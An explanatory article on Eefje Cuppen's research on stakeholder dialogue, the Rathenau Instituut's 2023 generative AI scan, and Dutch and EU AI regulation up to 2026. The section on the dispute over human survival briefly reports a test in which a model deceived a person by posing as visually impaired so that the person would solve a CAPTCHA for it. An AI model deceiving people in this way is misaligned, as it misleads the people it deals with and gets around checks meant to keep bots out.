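# Eefje Cuppen and the Rathenau Instituut on technology assessment and AI governance

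## Cuppen's research on stakeholder dialogue, to 2022

Technology assessment is research and dialogue on the social effects of a technology, meant to inform decisions while people can still change them. An assessment of a new fuel, for example, would cover whether it works, who pays for it, whose land it takes and which objections the people in charge have not yet heard. It is usually called parliamentary technology assessment when the body doing the work also has the task of informing a parliament.

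The Dutch technology assessment body is the Rathenau Instituut in The Hague, which dates from 1986 and falls administratively under the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences. It does research, organises dialogue and informs politicians and the public about the effects of science, technology and innovation on society, according to *The dutch Rathenau Instituut*, a profile by EPTA, the European network of such bodies. Its constitution gives it a specific task towards the Dutch parliament.

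Eefje Cuppen has directed the Rathenau Instituut since 1 October 2022. She took a master's degree in innovation sciences in Eindhoven in 2004, according to Leiden University's *Eefje Cuppen*. Her 2010 doctorate at VU Amsterdam was on the design of a participatory method for dialogues about environmental issues. She then spent ten years at Delft University of Technology, where, according to *Eefje Cuppen*, a PublicSpaces conference biography, she led a research programme on controversies and public participation in the energy transition. In 2020 she became professor of governance of sustainability at Leiden, a post she kept for one day a week after becoming director of the institute. The boards of the institute and of the Academy jointly appointed her director on the unanimous nomination of a committee that included staff. She succeeded Melanie Peters, who had died the year before. When the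 institute announced her appointment, Cuppen said she had followed it since her student days and admired its part in "putting societal issues around technology and innovation on the agenda".

Until 2022, Cuppen's research dealt mostly with energy and the environment. She repeatedly examined how people who disagree about a technology can learn from one another.

### Constructive conflict

Cuppen starts from the kind of policy problem that the planning scholars Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber called "wicked" in 1973. The stakes are high, the science is uncertain, and people disagree about both the goal and the means. Her standard case is energy from biomass (crops, wood, organic waste). Some people see it as a way to depend less on unstable oil and gas regions, others as a climate measure, and others as a threat to food supplies in poor countries. Anyone who tries to solve such a problem straight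 away risks finding a good solution to the wrong problem, which policy scholars call a type III error. Cuppen therefore wants a dialogue to begin by working out what the problem is. She defines learning as a better understanding of the range of perspectives on the problem and its solutions. A perspective, in her sense, is a coherent way of seeing both, which people in different organisations may share.

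Bringing a diverse group together does not by itself produce this learning. Psychological experiments that Cuppen reviewed found that groups tend to dwell on what everyone already knows and to avoid conflict. She therefore proposes that dialogue should bring out the diversity of perspectives and then confront the claims based on them. She calls this design principle constructive conflict, a term she took from management research.

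Cuppen borrows a definition of diversity from the policy scholar Andy Stirling. *Variety* is the number of categories in a group, *balance* is how evenly people are spread over them, and *disparity* is how different the categories are from each other. A class of British and Dutch students gains variety when Germans join it, balance when the nationalities come closer to equal numbers, and disparity if students from Botswana replace the Dutch.

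For a dialogue, variety means including every perspective that exists among the people concerned. Balance means giving each perspective the same number of seats, however many people outside the room hold it. Disparity means making sure to include marginal perspectives, those seldom heard in the dominant debate, because people learn most from what is new to them. But ideas can be too unfamiliar to learn from. Cuppen remarks that she would learn little from an advanced astronomy course, and she recommends including people who can translate between distant views. Because every perspective gets equal seats, the group can reveal which arguments exist but not how much public support they have.

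Conflict helps only under certain conditions. It should concern ideas rather than personalities, and it should stay manageable, which is partly a job for independent chairs. It should also be authentic. In an experiment by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, groups with a real dissenter found more and better solutions than groups whose dissenter held the same view but had been told to play devil's advocate.

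From this Cuppen derives three design steps:

1. **Select participants.** The organisers first find out which perspectives exist and then choose people from each.
2. **Articulate perspectives.** Like-minded people work out in small groups the reasoning behind their view, including assumptions they had never spelled out.
3. **Confront claims.** Mixed groups challenge those arguments.

In the third step, participants have to argue about a specific option, such as one particular biofuel, because they can test a claim about that fuel's energy balance. A perspective is a way of looking at the issue and can't be refuted, so trying to refute one ends in deadlock or bad feeling.

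Cuppen argues that organisers of a stakeholder dialogue should not require consensus, although much participatory practice aims for it. In her view, pressure to agree can lead participants to accept invalid assumptions and drop insights that policymakers could have used. A dialogue may still end in consensus, but she wants organisers to seek a synthesis, an overview of divergent ways to deal with the problem, with attention to measures that fit more than one perspective. She also objects to formats such as the consensus conference and the citizens' jury because, in her reading, they leave technical knowledge to experts and values to laypeople, even though it is an open question who has relevant knowledge about a wicked problem.

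The obvious objection is that stakeholder dialogue gives a minister who must decide soon only a well-ordered disagreement. Cuppen did not claim to have solved this problem. She left open for further research how to reach closure when nobody has to agree and how to carry the results into policy.

### Q methodology

The first design step depends on finding perspectives without assuming them beforehand. Organisers commonly select participants by type of organisation, inviting people from industry, environmental groups, ministries and so on. Cuppen, Breukers and colleagues (2010), in *Q methodology to select participants for a stakeholder dialogue on energy options*, compared this approach with selecting people by their actual views on biomass. Type of organisation was a poor guide to perspective, since people within one type held different views. It was still somewhat informative, because some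 types were more mixed than others and particular types dominated some of the perspectives.

The alternative was Q methodology, which the psychologist William Stephenson developed in the 1930s. Researchers collect what people say about an issue in reports, news items, debates and interviews, then cut this collection down to a few dozen statements that still cover the range of opinion. Each respondent ranks the statements on a grid from "most" to "least" according to their own view. The grid has few places at the extremes, so respondents have to weigh the statements against one another. The researchers then group the respondents whose rankings are alike.

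A small example shows what happens next. Three people rank five statements from +2 to −2:

| | Statement 1 | Statement 2 | Statement 3 | Statement 4 | Statement 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 2 |

Each row adds up to zero and the squares of its scores add up to 10, so the correlation between two people is the sum of the products of their scores, divided by 10. For A and B that is (2 + 2 + 0 + 2 + 2) / 10 = 0.8. For A and C it is (2 + 0 + 0 + 2 − 4) / 10 = 0, and for B and C it is (1 + 0 + 0 + 4 − 2) / 10 = 0.3. A and B share a perspective and C holds another. A and C both like statement 1 and dislike statement 4, but their disagreement over statement 5 cancels this out, because the correlation depends on the whole ranking.

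With dozens of respondents, the researchers use a statistical technique called factor analysis to find clusters of similar rankings. From each cluster, or factor, they derive an ideal ranking, which they interpret as a perspective with the help of the interviews. A respondent's *loading* on a factor measures how closely their ranking resembles the ideal one. Someone can load on one factor, several or none. These loadings make the method useful for choosing participants.

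The researchers still make choices that shape the result. A perspective cannot emerge if no statement lets people express it, and the researchers also have to judge how many factors to use. Cuppen claims that the categories come from the respondents and not from the analyst. This holds for the way statements combine into perspectives, but less well for the list of statements.

### The biomass dialogue

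The main trial of this approach was the Biomass Dialogue, a series of three workshops that Cuppen and other researchers ran in the Netherlands between May 2007 and May 2008. *Q Methodology to Support the Design and Evaluation of Stakeholder Dialogue* (Cuppen, 2013) describes the procedure in detail. The team gathered about 200 statements. Three members independently sorted these into categories, compared results and repeated the exercise until 62 remained. A pilot with five people who knew the debate reduced the set to 60. During the interviews, the team asked each respondent whether anything was missing. Few made suggestions, and most of these rephrased statements already in the set. This is a fair check, although people who have just spent an hour with 60 statements may not be well placed to notice what is missing.

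Seventy-five people sorted the statements. They worked for companies, research institutes, environmental and other non-governmental organisations, and all levels of government, and after each interview the team asked for the name of someone who thought differently. The analysis gave six perspectives:

| Perspective | Core of the view | People loading on it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all options open | Sustainability depends on the case, so exclude nothing in advance | 7 |
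| Hit the brakes | No biomass is sustainable yet; halt new applications | 14 |
| Support small-scale innovative initiatives | Back small Dutch entrepreneurs, whom the government overlooks | 3 |
| Security of supply with certified second-generation biomass | Replace fossil fuels through a world market, with certification | 7 |
| Efficiency the goal, biomass a means? | Do not overrate biomass; judge the energy balance of the whole chain | 7 |
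| Just do it, step by step | Act now on what is known and try a broad range | 4 |

The third and sixth perspectives were marginal, meaning that Cuppen could not recognise them in the dominant Dutch debate of the time. One respondent fitted none of the six and 32 fitted more than one, so the perspectives are best read as types that people match to differing degrees. Together, the six factors explained 46% of the variation in the rankings.

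The team invited forty people, divided equally among the six perspectives, in the hope that thirty would come. That meant six or seven invitations per perspective, but only three or four people loaded purely on each of the marginal ones. Some invitations must therefore have gone to people with mixed views, and Cuppen reports that the team also used the interviews to find them. About thirty people took part in all, but attendance at the three workshops was fifteen, seventeen and eleven, so the smallest averaged fewer than two people per perspective.

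To argue that a few participants can represent a perspective, Cuppen draws on the political theorists John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer, who proposed representing discourses where representing persons is not feasible. On that view, a dialogue needs someone who can voice a line of reasoning well, and a proportional delegation would add little. This is persuasive as long as that person attends, but nobody from the "security of supply" perspective attended more than one of the three workshops.

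In the first workshop, like-minded groups judged the sustainability of existing biomass chains, the routes from crop or waste to energy. The team presented these chains with cartoons and a page of text. Mixed groups then amended the arguments. Participants discovered that they had reached different verdicts partly because they were comparing the chains with different alternatives. One compared a biofuel with the fossil fuel it would replace, another with a renewable source or some other use of the same plants. By the end of the day, they agreed on a list of criteria for sustainability, although they had not been asked to reach consensus. They remained divided about the future. The second workshop produced three partial visions and the third a pathway to each, but time ran out before anyone could identify specific measures that suited several perspectives.

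In *A quasi-experimental evaluation of learning in a stakeholder dialogue on bio-energy*, Cuppen (2012) tested whether the participants had learned anything. She argued that such a test needs a measurable definition of the desired effect, a control condition, and repeatable methods that suit the problem. In the summer of 2008, eleven people who had attended at least two workshops sorted the sixty statements again, as did a control group of twelve people who had not taken part but whose first rankings closely resembled those of participants. Cuppen measured learning by the average loading on all six perspectives, which rose in the dialogue group and fell in the control group. The difference between the two changes was statistically significant (F(1,21) = 16.91, p < 0.01).

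Cuppen concludes that participants came to understand the diversity of perspectives better and were using the six perspectives to organize the statements. She hypothesizes that the control group's decline resulted from a year of negative news about biofuels and food prices, which people outside the dialogue had no such framework to interpret.

The control group is a strength of the study. Of the four comparable studies Cuppen discusses, two had no control group, and the other two did not test whether the changes in the two groups differed significantly. The measure is more open to doubt. A loading measures how closely someone's ranking resembles a perspective, not how well they understand it. The participants had also received a report describing the six perspectives and had worked with them for months, so part of the effect may be familiarity with the researchers' categories. Cuppen stresses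 that Q methodology was part of the intervention as well as the way its effect was measured. The evaluation forms do support her reading. One participant noted with apparent surprise that "even Shell thinks in a nuanced way".

### Gas futures

A later Delft project used the same approach to study the next fifty years of natural gas in the Netherlands, which had depended on its own gas since the Groningen field was discovered at the end of the 1950s. In *New future perspectives through constructive conflict*, Ligtvoet, Cuppen and colleagues (2016) reduced about 270 statements to 40 and had 57 people sort them, including one from the Rathenau Instituut. The sorting again produced six perspectives. Two were the familiar opposites, faith in gas and faith in renewables. The others included a future run by entrepreneurs and a future of austerity, the only one of the six in which living standards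 fall.

Two one-day workshops in the autumn of 2014, this time without a control group, drew about twenty people each. Of the fifteen who filled in a form after the first, fourteen said they had learned about other people's assumptions and ten about their own. Six reported new insights in their own thinking about the future.

The authors acknowledge several problems. One statement, on wood gasification, was too detailed to be useful, while statements about who makes the rules were lacking, so the perspectives did not cover that subject. The interviews dated from 2010 to 2012, before earthquakes caused by gas extraction became a national scandal, and the authors expected that respondents would choose differently if asked again. Hardly anyone believed in the austerity perspective, so the organisers filled that group with people who had given it at least a few points in a questionnaire. This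 comes close to the devil's advocacy that the method is meant to avoid, although participants who had to defend a view other than their favourite said they enjoyed it.

### From the dialogue to the decision

The gas workshops also produced strategies for government and industry, which Ligtvoet and colleagues call "rather generic". They found no government strategy that worked under every perspective, because each perspective gave the government a different role. Learning among twenty people also does not amount to a change in policy, and by 2018 Cuppen had begun to look for such change outside organised dialogue.

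In *The value of social conflicts. Critiquing invited participation in energy projects*, Cuppen (2018) argues that invited participation, meaning any process set up by a government, company or university, is never enough, however well it is run. Institutions draw boundaries, and people often protest against those boundaries. People also work out what they value only once a project threatens a particular place, and new groups form to defend it. In the province of Groningen, opponents of a wind farm objected that the region had already given up its peat and then its gas. The Dutch dispute over shale gas began with local safety and grew into a national debate about whether the country should want shale gas at all. Cuppen proposes treating such conflict as participation that citizens organise for themselves. She cites the science scholar Arie Rip, who wrote in 1986 that controversies amount to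 "informal technology assessment".

The argument also applies to her own earlier method. A Q study records perspectives at the time of the interviews, but Cuppen now asked for methods that follow opinions over time. She also wanted a route, which she calls backflow, by which the values and knowledge that surface in public conflict return to formal decision-making. She did not say how to build one, but she pointed out that it would be hard because officials derive legitimacy from correct procedure, while protesters also want recognition as people with a legitimate stake.

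Evidence on whether backflow occurs came later, in a study Cuppen published with a Leiden colleague after moving to the institute. For *To wind up changed*, de Looze and Cuppen (2023) examined policy documents on Dutch onshore wind energy from 2013 to 2022 and interviewed seventeen experts. They found that conflict had led to some changes. Planning moved from the national government to thirty regions, and the 2019 Climate Agreement set a target of 50% local ownership for large renewable projects on land. But norms had changed more than rules. The ownership target is not legally binding, and there was little institutional change on noise and health, which were among the most common grievances. The causal link rests largely on the judgement of the interviewees, most of them professionals in the field. The interviewees also said that, despite official commitments to inclusion, citizens who are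 hard to reach or who disagree were still often left out.

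## The Rathenau Instituut under Cuppen and its report on generative AI, 2022 to 2024

Cuppen's research had left open how the results of a dialogue reach decision-makers. The Rathenau Instituut, which she joined in October 2022, has a formal route to them. A ministerial decree gives it the task of contributing to public debate and political judgement on science and technology, especially in both houses of the Dutch parliament and in the European Parliament. Its second task is to study how the science system works.

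### How the institute works

The ministry of education, culture and science (OCW) provides most of the Rathenau Instituut's funding. The institute's income in 2025 was 7.1 million euros, according to its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026). The ministry's basic grant made up 6.0 million of this, and 1.1 million came from outside sources such as other ministries and EU research programmes. The institute wants outside funding to be at most 20% of the basic grant, and in 2025 it was 18%.

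Under the Ministerie van OCW's *Instellingbesluit Rathenau Instituut* (2009), the decree now in force, the minister appoints the institute's board, which nominates its own members. The Academy appoints the director with the board's agreement and must safeguard the institute's independence. If the Academy and the institute disagree about that independence, the minister can appoint a mediator whose advice binds both. The institute checks whether an outside project fits its legal tasks and whether it may publish the results. These rules protect the institute better against the Academy than against the ministry, which funds it, appoints its board and chooses the mediator.

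Every two years, the board adopts a work programme after consulting the Academy, the government's scientific council and the minister. The minister adds an opinion and sends the programme to parliament. The themes, including digitalisation, largely carry over from one programme to the next.

Besides reports, the Rathenau Instituut offers politicians messages to parliament (short notes written for a particular debate or decision), round tables, technical briefings and talks with party groups, according to its leaflet for members of the lower house's digital affairs committee. Committees can request research directly, without a motion or the involvement of a ministry.

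The documented changes under Cuppen followed an outside evaluation of the institute covering 2017 to 2022, mostly before her tenure. The minister relayed the evaluators' very positive verdict in the Ministerie van OCW's *Aanbieding evaluatierapport Rathenau Instituut 2017-2022* (2023). They advised the institute to define public values more clearly and to appear more often in the media as an independent interpreter. By 2025, the lines of the work programme ran for six years, with a check every two, and six sounding-board groups had replaced the single programme council. The board and management had also agreed on a quality review every two years. The annual report describes these changes as board decisions, some made with the ministry or the management, so Cuppen's own role is unclear.

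### How the scan came about

OpenAI launched ChatGPT less than two months after Cuppen took office. The Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations then asked the Rathenau Instituut for an overview of generative AI, AI systems that produce text, images, sound or code on request. The institute's *Generative AI* came out on 6 December 2023, and an English version with some updates followed in March 2024. It is a "scan", a short study for policymakers and politicians, and it gives the institute's views rather than Cuppen's.

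The researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed eight experts and held a workshop with twelve policy officials, six of them from the ministry that had asked for the study. Two AI professors checked the technical chapter. Most of the interviewees worked in ethics, law or governance. No AI developer, artists' organisation or trade union is listed, although the scan deals with the interests of all three. In her own research, Cuppen tells organisers to include every perspective, and by that standard this was a narrow group. But the scan was a quick survey of existing knowledge, and the institute announced a separate dialogue with citizens.

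### The technology as it stood in 2023

A language model calculates which word is most likely to fill a gap. In "I'm eating a ... with cheese", that word is "sandwich". To build such a model, developers collect and filter huge amounts of text and other data, then train the model to find patterns in the data. They then fine-tune it for particular tasks, partly by having people judge its answers, and build it into a product such as a chatbot or a search engine.

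Because the initial training is general, one model can serve many purposes. The institute saw this as the break with "narrow" AI, which developers train for a single task. The scan puts the cost of training a model comparable to those of the big technology companies at about 100 million dollars, an expense that left development mostly to those companies.

The weaknesses came from the statistical method, because a likely answer can be false. For example, Google's chatbot Bard named Hugo de Jonge, a Christian Democrat minister, as the lead candidate of the VVD, a rival party. Developers only partly understood how their models arrived at an answer, and researchers disagreed about whether a system that calculates probabilities could represent concepts and causes. The institute concluded that the technology was not yet good enough for important processes such as medical diagnosis.

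It nevertheless expected a lot from generative AI and sorted the uses into four roles, each with its own doubts:

| Role | Example | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Learning tool | A student looks things up with a chatbot | Are the answers reliable, and what skills does the student acquire? |
| Production tool | An employee has a summary or an image made | Is the quality good enough, and do workers want to hand over the task? |
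| Problem solver | A laboratory searches for new medicines | Can people trace how the system reached its result? |
| Experience tool | A user talks to a digital friend | Does this enrich someone's life or harm it? |

Hopes for generative AI were high partly because it could speed up the search for medicines. There are between 10<sup>23</sup> and 10<sup>63</sup> molecular structures to explore, and a trained model can go through them much faster than earlier methods. In hospitals, generative AI could take over record-keeping and leave staff more time for patients. One study of customer service workers found that real-time suggestions from an AI system helped the less experienced most, because the system had learned from their most productive colleagues. Most of the chapter on opportunities consists of predictions, and the researchers warned that few studies of real use existed.

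By late 2026 much of this assessment was out of date. The institute had expected the systems to improve at various tasks, combine more kinds of data and work with other programs more often, and all of this happened. Its verdict on diagnosis no longer accurately describes what the systems can do.

People should still be able to trace how a system reached its result, however capable the system is. The scan bases this demand on accountability, because people must be able to get redress for errors and establish who is responsible for preventing them.

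### Known risks and new ones

The institute judged the risks by their effect on public values, its term for what technology policy should protect, such as privacy, autonomy, safety, fairness and democratic control. It concluded that generative AI amplifies the known risks of digitalisation and adds new ones.

Discrimination was already a known risk. A model picks up the prejudices in its training data, and developers could carefully clean only fairly small data sets. Many applications build on the same model, so the same bias can turn up in all of them.

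Generative AI puts privacy at risk during use as well as training. A system can infer someone's political preferences or health from the way they write. European data protection law gives extra protection to some sensitive data, but not to everything a model can infer, such as emotions. Generative AI also makes disinformation cheaper to produce. By March 2024, the American watchdog NewsGuard had counted 739 AI-generated news sites that ran with little or no human oversight and produced false claims.

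The researchers called a risk new if it had played little or no part in digitalisation and AI policy over the previous four years. The word therefore refers to a risk's place on the policy agenda, not its age, since disputes about copyright and worries about automation are much older than generative AI.

Copyright is the clearest example. Models depend on the work of writers, artists, translators and programmers. Under the rules of the time, these makers had to reserve their rights, although they could not easily find out whether a developer had used their work. Developers cannot simply remove a style from a model, and its output can compete with the maker's work while being different enough to be legal. The institute left politicians to choose between AI-friendly copyright and copyright that protects makers.

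The evidence on human development was thinner. Pupils who let a chatbot write their essays may never learn to write one. People who get used to a chatbot's endless patience may forget how to deal with other people. Art may converge on the styles that already dominate the training data. Most of these worries appear in the scan as questions, alongside some possible benefits. People can use AI to refine skills they already have, attachment to a machine can have positive aspects, and new artistic genres may emerge.

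### Who gains, who pays and who decides

Technology companies stand to gain most, because generative AI strengthens their already strong position. Some of the harm falls on creators and on the low-paid workers, often in poorer countries, who look at hateful or violent material so that a model will produce less of it. Generative AI also harms the environment. One study estimated that a chat of 20 to 50 replies uses half a litre of cooling water, although researchers had no standard method for measuring the environmental impact of AI.

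The institute found it uncertain whether generative AI would help or harm employees in general. OpenAI's chief executive predicted job losses, while the International Labour Organisation expected AI mainly to support workers. Earlier waves of technology had created more jobs than they eliminated. But a job can also get worse without disappearing, for example if AI takes over the challenging parts.

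In the scan, democracy is the theme that connects all these risks. Citizens need reliable information to form an opinion, and their representatives need an accurate picture of what citizens think. Generative AI can distort both, for instance when someone floods a public consultation with machine-written submissions.

The institute's other reason is the power of a few companies, which decide which data go into a model, what it filters out, and who may use it at what price. These decisions largely determine which values an application respects, so a society with no influence over the companies has little control over bias or privacy. Scientists also have trouble checking the companies' claims without access to the training data. The institute wanted more alternatives like BLOOM, an open model built by a collective of scientists and developers, but it warned that Meta's Llama 2 was open only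 to a limited degree.

### The dispute over human survival

In 2023 several experts and technology companies warned that AI might threaten humanity's survival. They were concerned about artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that perform so many tasks so well that they act with great autonomy. They argued that such systems might start large-scale operations to pursue goals that neither developers nor users intended. Critics answered that this was speculative and distracted from existing harms, such as unreliable answers, bias and a lack of transparency.

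The institute did not side with either group, but it did report a case that supports the first. In a test, a model needed a human to solve a visual puzzle that websites use to keep out robots, and it got help by pretending to be a visually impaired person. The scan's conclusions, however, rest on points that do not depend on the dispute: the systems are no longer narrow, they already affect society, and existing policy may be too weak.

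This is a defensible basis for advice when experts disagree, but it has a drawback. None of the recommendations deals specifically with loss of control over an AI system, and the scan does not help politicians judge how likely that is. The researchers set out the two perspectives but did not confront their claims with each other, which Cuppen's principle of constructive conflict would require.

### Recommendations and the verdict on the AI Act

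The institute saw a real possibility that current and planned policies would fall short. It proposed that the Dutch government should:

1. make it possible to take harmful applications off the market;
2. make legal frameworks future-proof, for example by considering extra protection for data about mood, speech, face and body, and give supervisors enough money and expertise;
3. invest in international AI policy, since the developers work across borders;
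4. set an ambitious agenda for socially responsible generative AI, including public alternatives and research into how models work;
5. encourage public debate on whether generative AI is desirable, and where.

The first proposal depended on the AI Act, the European Union's regulation of AI, which was still under negotiation when the scan came out. In theory, the Act would let supervisors remove an application that failed to meet its standards. The institute saw three problems: most providers lacked the knowledge of human rights to check their own products, supervisors would have to deal with many providers, and they would have to coordinate across several fields of law.

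The third, more fundamental problem was that product safety law works with measurable limits, such as those for smartphone radiation. There is no such limit for discrimination, and the methods for detecting bias rest on different ideas of what is fair. The institute expected that standards organisations and courts would end up deciding when the risk is acceptable and for whom, and it wanted politicians and citizens to stay involved. It also suggested strengthening the Act with a permit system, in which a supervisor approves an AI application before its release.

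In November 2023 countries including Germany, France and Italy objected that the rules for foundation models, the general models on which others build applications, would hamper start-ups. The researchers mention this objection in a footnote but do not weigh it, even though a permit system would add to the burden.

The scan points to a public alternative, GPT-NL, a Dutch language model for which the government had made 13.5 million euros available. It puts the cost of training a model on the scale of the big companies' at 100 million dollars. The Dutch funding might pay for a useful model for the country's public bodies, but hardly for a general competitor.

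The institute also addressed users. The Rathenau Instituut's *Risks of generative AI necessitate restraint in use*, which announced the scan, quotes research coordinator Linda Kool, who said that until new policy takes effect, people and organisations have to judge for themselves whether responsible use is possible. This is milder than the headline, since the institute wanted people to make a deliberate choice and did not tell them to stop. It also cited researchers who refused to use generative AI, however, and UNESCO's call to keep it out of education for children under 13.

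### The government's own use of generative AI

Five days after the scan came out, the ministry that had requested it took a provisional position on central government's use of generative AI. In a letter to parliament (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2023), State Secretary Van Huffelen wrote that many civil servants were already experimenting with tools such as ChatGPT and that their organisations wanted guidelines. She relied on advice from the state's lawyer and the data protection authority, and did not mention the scan.

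Van Huffelen reasoned that a government body using a public tool without a contract has to accept the provider's terms. It cannot negotiate what happens to the data it enters, and it gets no guarantees about the origin of the training data. She therefore ruled out such tools in principle wherever their use might break the law, unless provider and user could show that they complied. Before any use of generative AI, including pilots, an organisation had to assess the risks to personal data and human rights and ask its chief information officer and data protection officer for advice. She stressed that this was not a categorical ban and that experiments remained possible.

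The ministry and the institute thus agreed on the privacy and copyright problems. But Van Huffelen started with compliance with existing law and left the deeper ethical discussion for later. The institute's question about responsible use also covered issues such as exploitation and sustainability.

In April 2025 State Secretary Szabó replaced the provisional position with a government-wide one. Officials had drawn it up with the umbrella organisations of municipalities, provinces and water boards, according to the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Beslisnota Overheidsbreed standpunt inzet generatieve AI* (2025). The Dutch IT news site Computable described the new policy as a relaxation. The policy allowed AI systems in a controlled environment outside live operations, as long as users entered no sensitive or confidential data. Organisations had until the end of 2025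 to comply.

Szabó explained the change in a covering letter from the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties (2025). Government organisations had found the 2023 position unclear on some points and often too restrictive. They had since gained experience in pilots, and organisations outside government were using the technology more widely. He wanted a position that every tier of government could work with and that left room for the opportunities. A January version, *Het overheidsbrede standpunt voor de inzet van generatieve AI* (2025), lists simpler administrative processes, stronger data analysis and better communication as opportunities, and acknowledges that government use carries risks.

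Members of parliament were also pressing for wider use of generative AI. In *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2025), Erkens and Buijsse of the VVD asked Szabó about a report that estimated generative AI could save the public sector up to 20 billion euros.

Szabó argued for wider use on the grounds of workability and expected benefits. In his letter, he gave no results from the pilots and did not say whether providers had solved the problems Van Huffelen had listed in 2023, such as personal data in the training material and how little people could do to have false information about themselves corrected. The pilots may well have justified the change, but parliament could not tell from the letter. In response to a motion, Szabó promised to investigate how AI models could in principle run on the government's own systems. That would give public bodies more control over their data, though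 they might still depend on a large technology company for the model.

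## Advice on AI rules in the Netherlands and the EU, 2024 to 2026

In its 2023 scan, the Rathenau Instituut warned that standards organisations and courts would end up deciding which risks of AI are acceptable. The EU published the AI Act in July 2024. In 2026 it postponed the Act's main obligations, partly because the standards for the Act were late.

### The AI Act and the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, according to the European Commission's online guide *AI Act*. It bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. It allows uses that can seriously harm people's health, safety or rights only under strict conditions. These high-risk uses include software that scores exams, sorts job applications or helps decide who gets a loan. At the third level the main duty is openness, so users must be told that a chatbot is a machine.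 The Act imposes no duties on most other systems. General-purpose (or foundation) models have separate rules.

Standards turn these general requirements into technical ones. Under the law, a company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply. In May 2023, the Commission asked the standards organisations for standards on high-risk systems, but they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline the service keeps up to date.

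By then the EU had changed the law. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus, two regulations to simplify EU digital laws. Rijo reports in *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026) that the Commission expected them to save businesses up to 5 billion euros in administrative costs by 2029.

The regulation on AI passed quickly. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council, which represents the member states, followed on 29 June. The Commission had wanted the high-risk rules to start once the standards were available, but Parliament insisted on fixed dates. If the standards are late again, the rules will therefore apply without them. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, which announced the final vote, also describes a new ban on AI systems that make sexual images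 of real people without their consent. The timetable is now as follows:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on non-consensual sexual images; the duty to mark AI-generated content, for systems already on the market |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring |
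| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into products |

The other regulation, on data, is not yet law. It would amend the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and its most disputed change concerned the definition of personal data. Under the Commission's text, information would not count as personal for an organisation that cannot reasonably identify the person behind it. A company that holds patient records without names and has no means of identifying the patients could then treat the records as non-personal data. The Commission also wanted to confirm that AI developers can rely on their "legitimate interest" to process personal data without consent.

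The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). They kept the existing definition of personal data but accepted the use of sensitive data for training AI, with safeguards, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. In *AI*, the privacy organisation noyb sees "massive loopholes for AI" in this position. Negotiations can start only when Parliament has a position too. In mid-November the changes were still plans, according to the German news site netzpolitik.org's article collection *Digitaler Omnibus*.

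### Dutch oversight of government algorithms

The Netherlands had reason to watch its government's algorithms before the AI Act existed. In the childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded repayments that ruined many of them. It used an algorithm that selected applications for checks and treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

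Since December 2022, public bodies have been able to describe their algorithms in a national register, where citizens and journalists can look up what each one is for. Registration was voluntary at first, so an algorithm missing from the register could still be in use. The government also developed a framework of rules for algorithms and a method for assessing their effect on human rights.

The data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the tax authority in 2021 for its discriminatory use of nationality data. It has since also become the coordinating supervisor for AI and algorithms, which involves publishing regular reports on risks and helping prepare for supervision under the AI Act. In *Verantwoord vooruit* (February 2026), the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says generative AI can be developed and used lawfully under the GDPR. But it warns that sensitive data are being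 concentrated in these systems at unprecedented speed, which leaves people vulnerable and the EU dependent on outsiders.

### A note for the Jetten cabinet

The institute's advice to the cabinet of Rob Jetten, which took office in early 2026, also begins with digital dependence. The note, *Naar een beter digitaal Nederland* ("Towards a better digital Netherlands"), comments on six ambitions in the coalition agreement between D66, VVD and CDA. Fifteen researchers wrote it, but Cuppen was not one of them.

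The institute welcomed the breadth of the cabinet's plans. Its main concern was that the cabinet would promote AI and remove obstacles to it without asking often enough what the technology was for.

### Digital dependence

When the institute wrote its note, the American company Kyndryl was about to take over Solvinity, a Dutch cloud provider. The institute saw a danger that the takeover could let the American government access Dutch data or block the service. American law already allows the authorities to demand data about people outside the United States. In 2025 the United States had threatened to cut off the International Criminal Court from Microsoft, and the court felt forced to change supplier.

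The institute also warns that organisations that outsource their digital processes can gradually hand control of their core work to technology companies, which then increasingly determine how people communicate and what they share.

Dutch politicians broadly agree that this dependence should shrink. The institute gives two reasons for the lack of progress. The first is that the government has not chosen a goal. It could want a larger market share for European companies, public ownership of some infrastructure, or stricter terms for the American suppliers. Its motive could be security, competitiveness or democratic control. These goals and motives lead to different policies. For example, a back-up supplier may be enough to protect against sanctions, but it gives citizens no say over how a system works.

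The second reason is that public bodies keep buying from the same companies. The tax authority, customs and the benefits office had just decided to move to Microsoft 365. The research organisation TNO found a sharp rise in the government's use of generative AI, much of it running on American models.

The institute recommends mapping the country's critical digital infrastructure, including companies that foreign buyers might take over, and checking whether the government has the power to intervene. It also wants a practical list of alternatives, tenders that give other suppliers a better chance, and less government communication through the big platforms.

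These steps are useful, but the institute does not say which goal it would choose. Leaving that choice to politicians fits its task, but it means the note cannot settle the hardest cases, such as the tax authority's. According to the Computable article the institute cites, no European alternative to Microsoft 365 was available.

### Platforms and their business models

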